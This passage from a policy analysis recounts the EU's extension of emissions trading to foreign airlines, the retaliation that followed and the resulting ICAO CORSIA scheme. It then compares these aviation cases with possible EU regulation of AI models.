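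The airlines also argued that the scheme was an illegal charge on fuel. The Court disagreed because the cost depended on the market price of allowances and on how many the airline had received free, so it had no direct link to the amount of fuel used. The Court relied on the aircraft's presence in the EU and did not need the effects doctrine.

Foreign governments rejected the result. In February 2012, China barred its airlines from joining the scheme, or raising fares because of it, without government approval. India also told its airlines not to comply. In March, Airbus said that China was holding up orders for dozens of its aircraft. In September, the US Senate passed a bill directing the Transportation Secretary to prohibit American airlines from taking part if he found a ban to be in the public interest.

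On 12 November 2012 the Commission announced that it would suspend the scheme for flights between Europe and the rest of the world. Flights within Europe, including those by foreign airlines, stayed in the scheme. President Obama signed the American bill 15 days later, so its enactment did not cause the suspension, but the Commission knew that the bill would probably become law.

In October 2013, ICAO's members agreed to develop a global scheme, and in 2016 they adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines in CORSIA don't need an allowance for every tonne. They pay for emission cuts elsewhere to compensate for the growth of emissions above a baseline, which is 85% of the 2019 level from 2024 onwards. Until 2032, the calculation is:

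credits an airline needs = its emissions × (sector emissions − baseline) ÷ sector emissions

Suppose the flights in CORSIA emit 100 million tonnes in a year and the baseline is 85 million. The excess is 15% of the total, so an airline that emitted 100,000 tonnes would need 15,000 credits. Under the EU system it would have to surrender 100,000 allowances, and it would now get almost none of them free.

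### Retreat or successful pressure

One reading is that the EU was legally right but had to retreat. Within a year of winning in court, it suspended the scheme for intercontinental flights. It presented the suspension as a short pause but repeatedly extended it. Chinese and US airlines never had to surrender allowances for their long-haul flights to Europe. The timing also fits this reading, since the suspension followed threats to Airbus and to airlines' ability to comply.

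On the other reading, the EU's pressure produced the international scheme. ICAO had discussed aviation emissions for years, but its members agreed to develop a global scheme less than a year after the suspension. The EU had made the suspension temporary, so airlines would face the full EU scheme again if the talks failed. Many airlines preferred one global system to a different charge in each region, so they had a reason to support the talks.

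Both readings seem partly right. The EU could not impose its own scheme on large countries, but its threat to do so probably made them agree to a weaker one sooner. It is hard to know how much sooner, because ICAO had already set a goal in 2010 to stop net emissions from growing from 2020 onward.

CORSIA is much weaker than the EU wanted. It allows emissions to grow as long as airlines buy credits, and a credit helps the climate only if it pays for an emission cut that would not have happened anyway. Airlines did not have to buy any credits for 2021 to 2023 because the pandemic had kept emissions below the baseline then in use. Participation was voluntary for countries until the end of 2026, and China, India and Russia did not volunteer. Participation becomes compulsory for most large aviation countries in 2027, but ICAO cannot fine an airline or a government that ignores the scheme.

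The EU kept some leverage through a 2023 directive, which required the Commission to assess CORSIA by July 2026 and, if the scheme was too weak, to propose applying EU emissions trading from 2027 to flights departing for the rest of the world.

### Comparing the cases

| | EU Air Safety List | American ratings | EU emissions trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed international standard | Yes, from ICAO | Yes, from ICAO | None when the scheme began |
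| Ability to inspect | Aircraft at EU airports, and visits abroad | Visits to the foreign authority | Airlines' emissions reports, checked by outside verifiers |
| Cost of losing the market | All flights to, from and over the EU | New routes and sales through American partners | All EU flights, but only as a last resort |
| Retaliation by large states | Little | Little | Strong |

Whether a country had already agreed to the standard seems to matter most. Mexico and Kyrgyzstan had accepted ICAO's safety rules, so the FAA and the Commission were asking them to meet their own commitments. China, by contrast, had never agreed to pay the EU for emissions over the Pacific. AI models are closer to the emissions case, because states have not agreed on a test for dangerous capabilities. If they did, an EU finding based on that test would be much harder to dismiss as European policy.

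Inspection is easier in aviation because an airline must satisfy EASA before its first flight to the EU and can lose its access if it won't answer questions. An AI developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before it sells a model, and it doesn't automatically lose access to the EU market if it refuses an evaluation.

How much a company loses if it loses access to the EU market varies in both industries. An airline whose passengers want to go to Paris can't replace that route with one to Tokyo. This gives the EU leverage, mostly over airlines that want to fly to Europe. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model outside the EU.

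The safety cases are weak evidence of how a large state would react to a costly finding. None of the 16 countries with a general EU ban in June 2026 has an airline industry comparable to that of the United States or China. The FAA did downgrade Russia, a large state, in April 2022, but there were no regular flights between Russia and the United States at the time, according to O'Connor's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating*. The EU had also closed its airspace to Russian airlines before it put them on the list. China was in Category 1 in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), so it had no reason to object.

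The Commission believes that technical help has also made countries less likely to retaliate against the Air Safety List. Such help might work with a government that wants to improve its supervision but lacks experts. It would be less persuasive to the United States or China, which have their own AI experts and strongly resisted the emissions scheme.

The most important difference between aircraft and AI models is that an aircraft must land in the EU to serve passengers there, so officials can inspect it or refuse it entry. Some airlines have tried to avoid a ban by moving their aircraft, managers and staff to another country, but the Commission could investigate the successor airline too. A banned aircraft can't crash at a European airport, but a banned AI model can still do harm in the EU from a server abroad or through copies of its weights.

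In this respect, too, AI models are more like carbon emissions than unsafe aircraft. Carbon dioxide from a flight between Chicago and Tokyo warms Europe as much as the same amount from a flight between Chicago and Paris, but the EU's directive did not cover the Tokyo flight. The EU could reach those emissions only through an international scheme, which was much weaker than its own.
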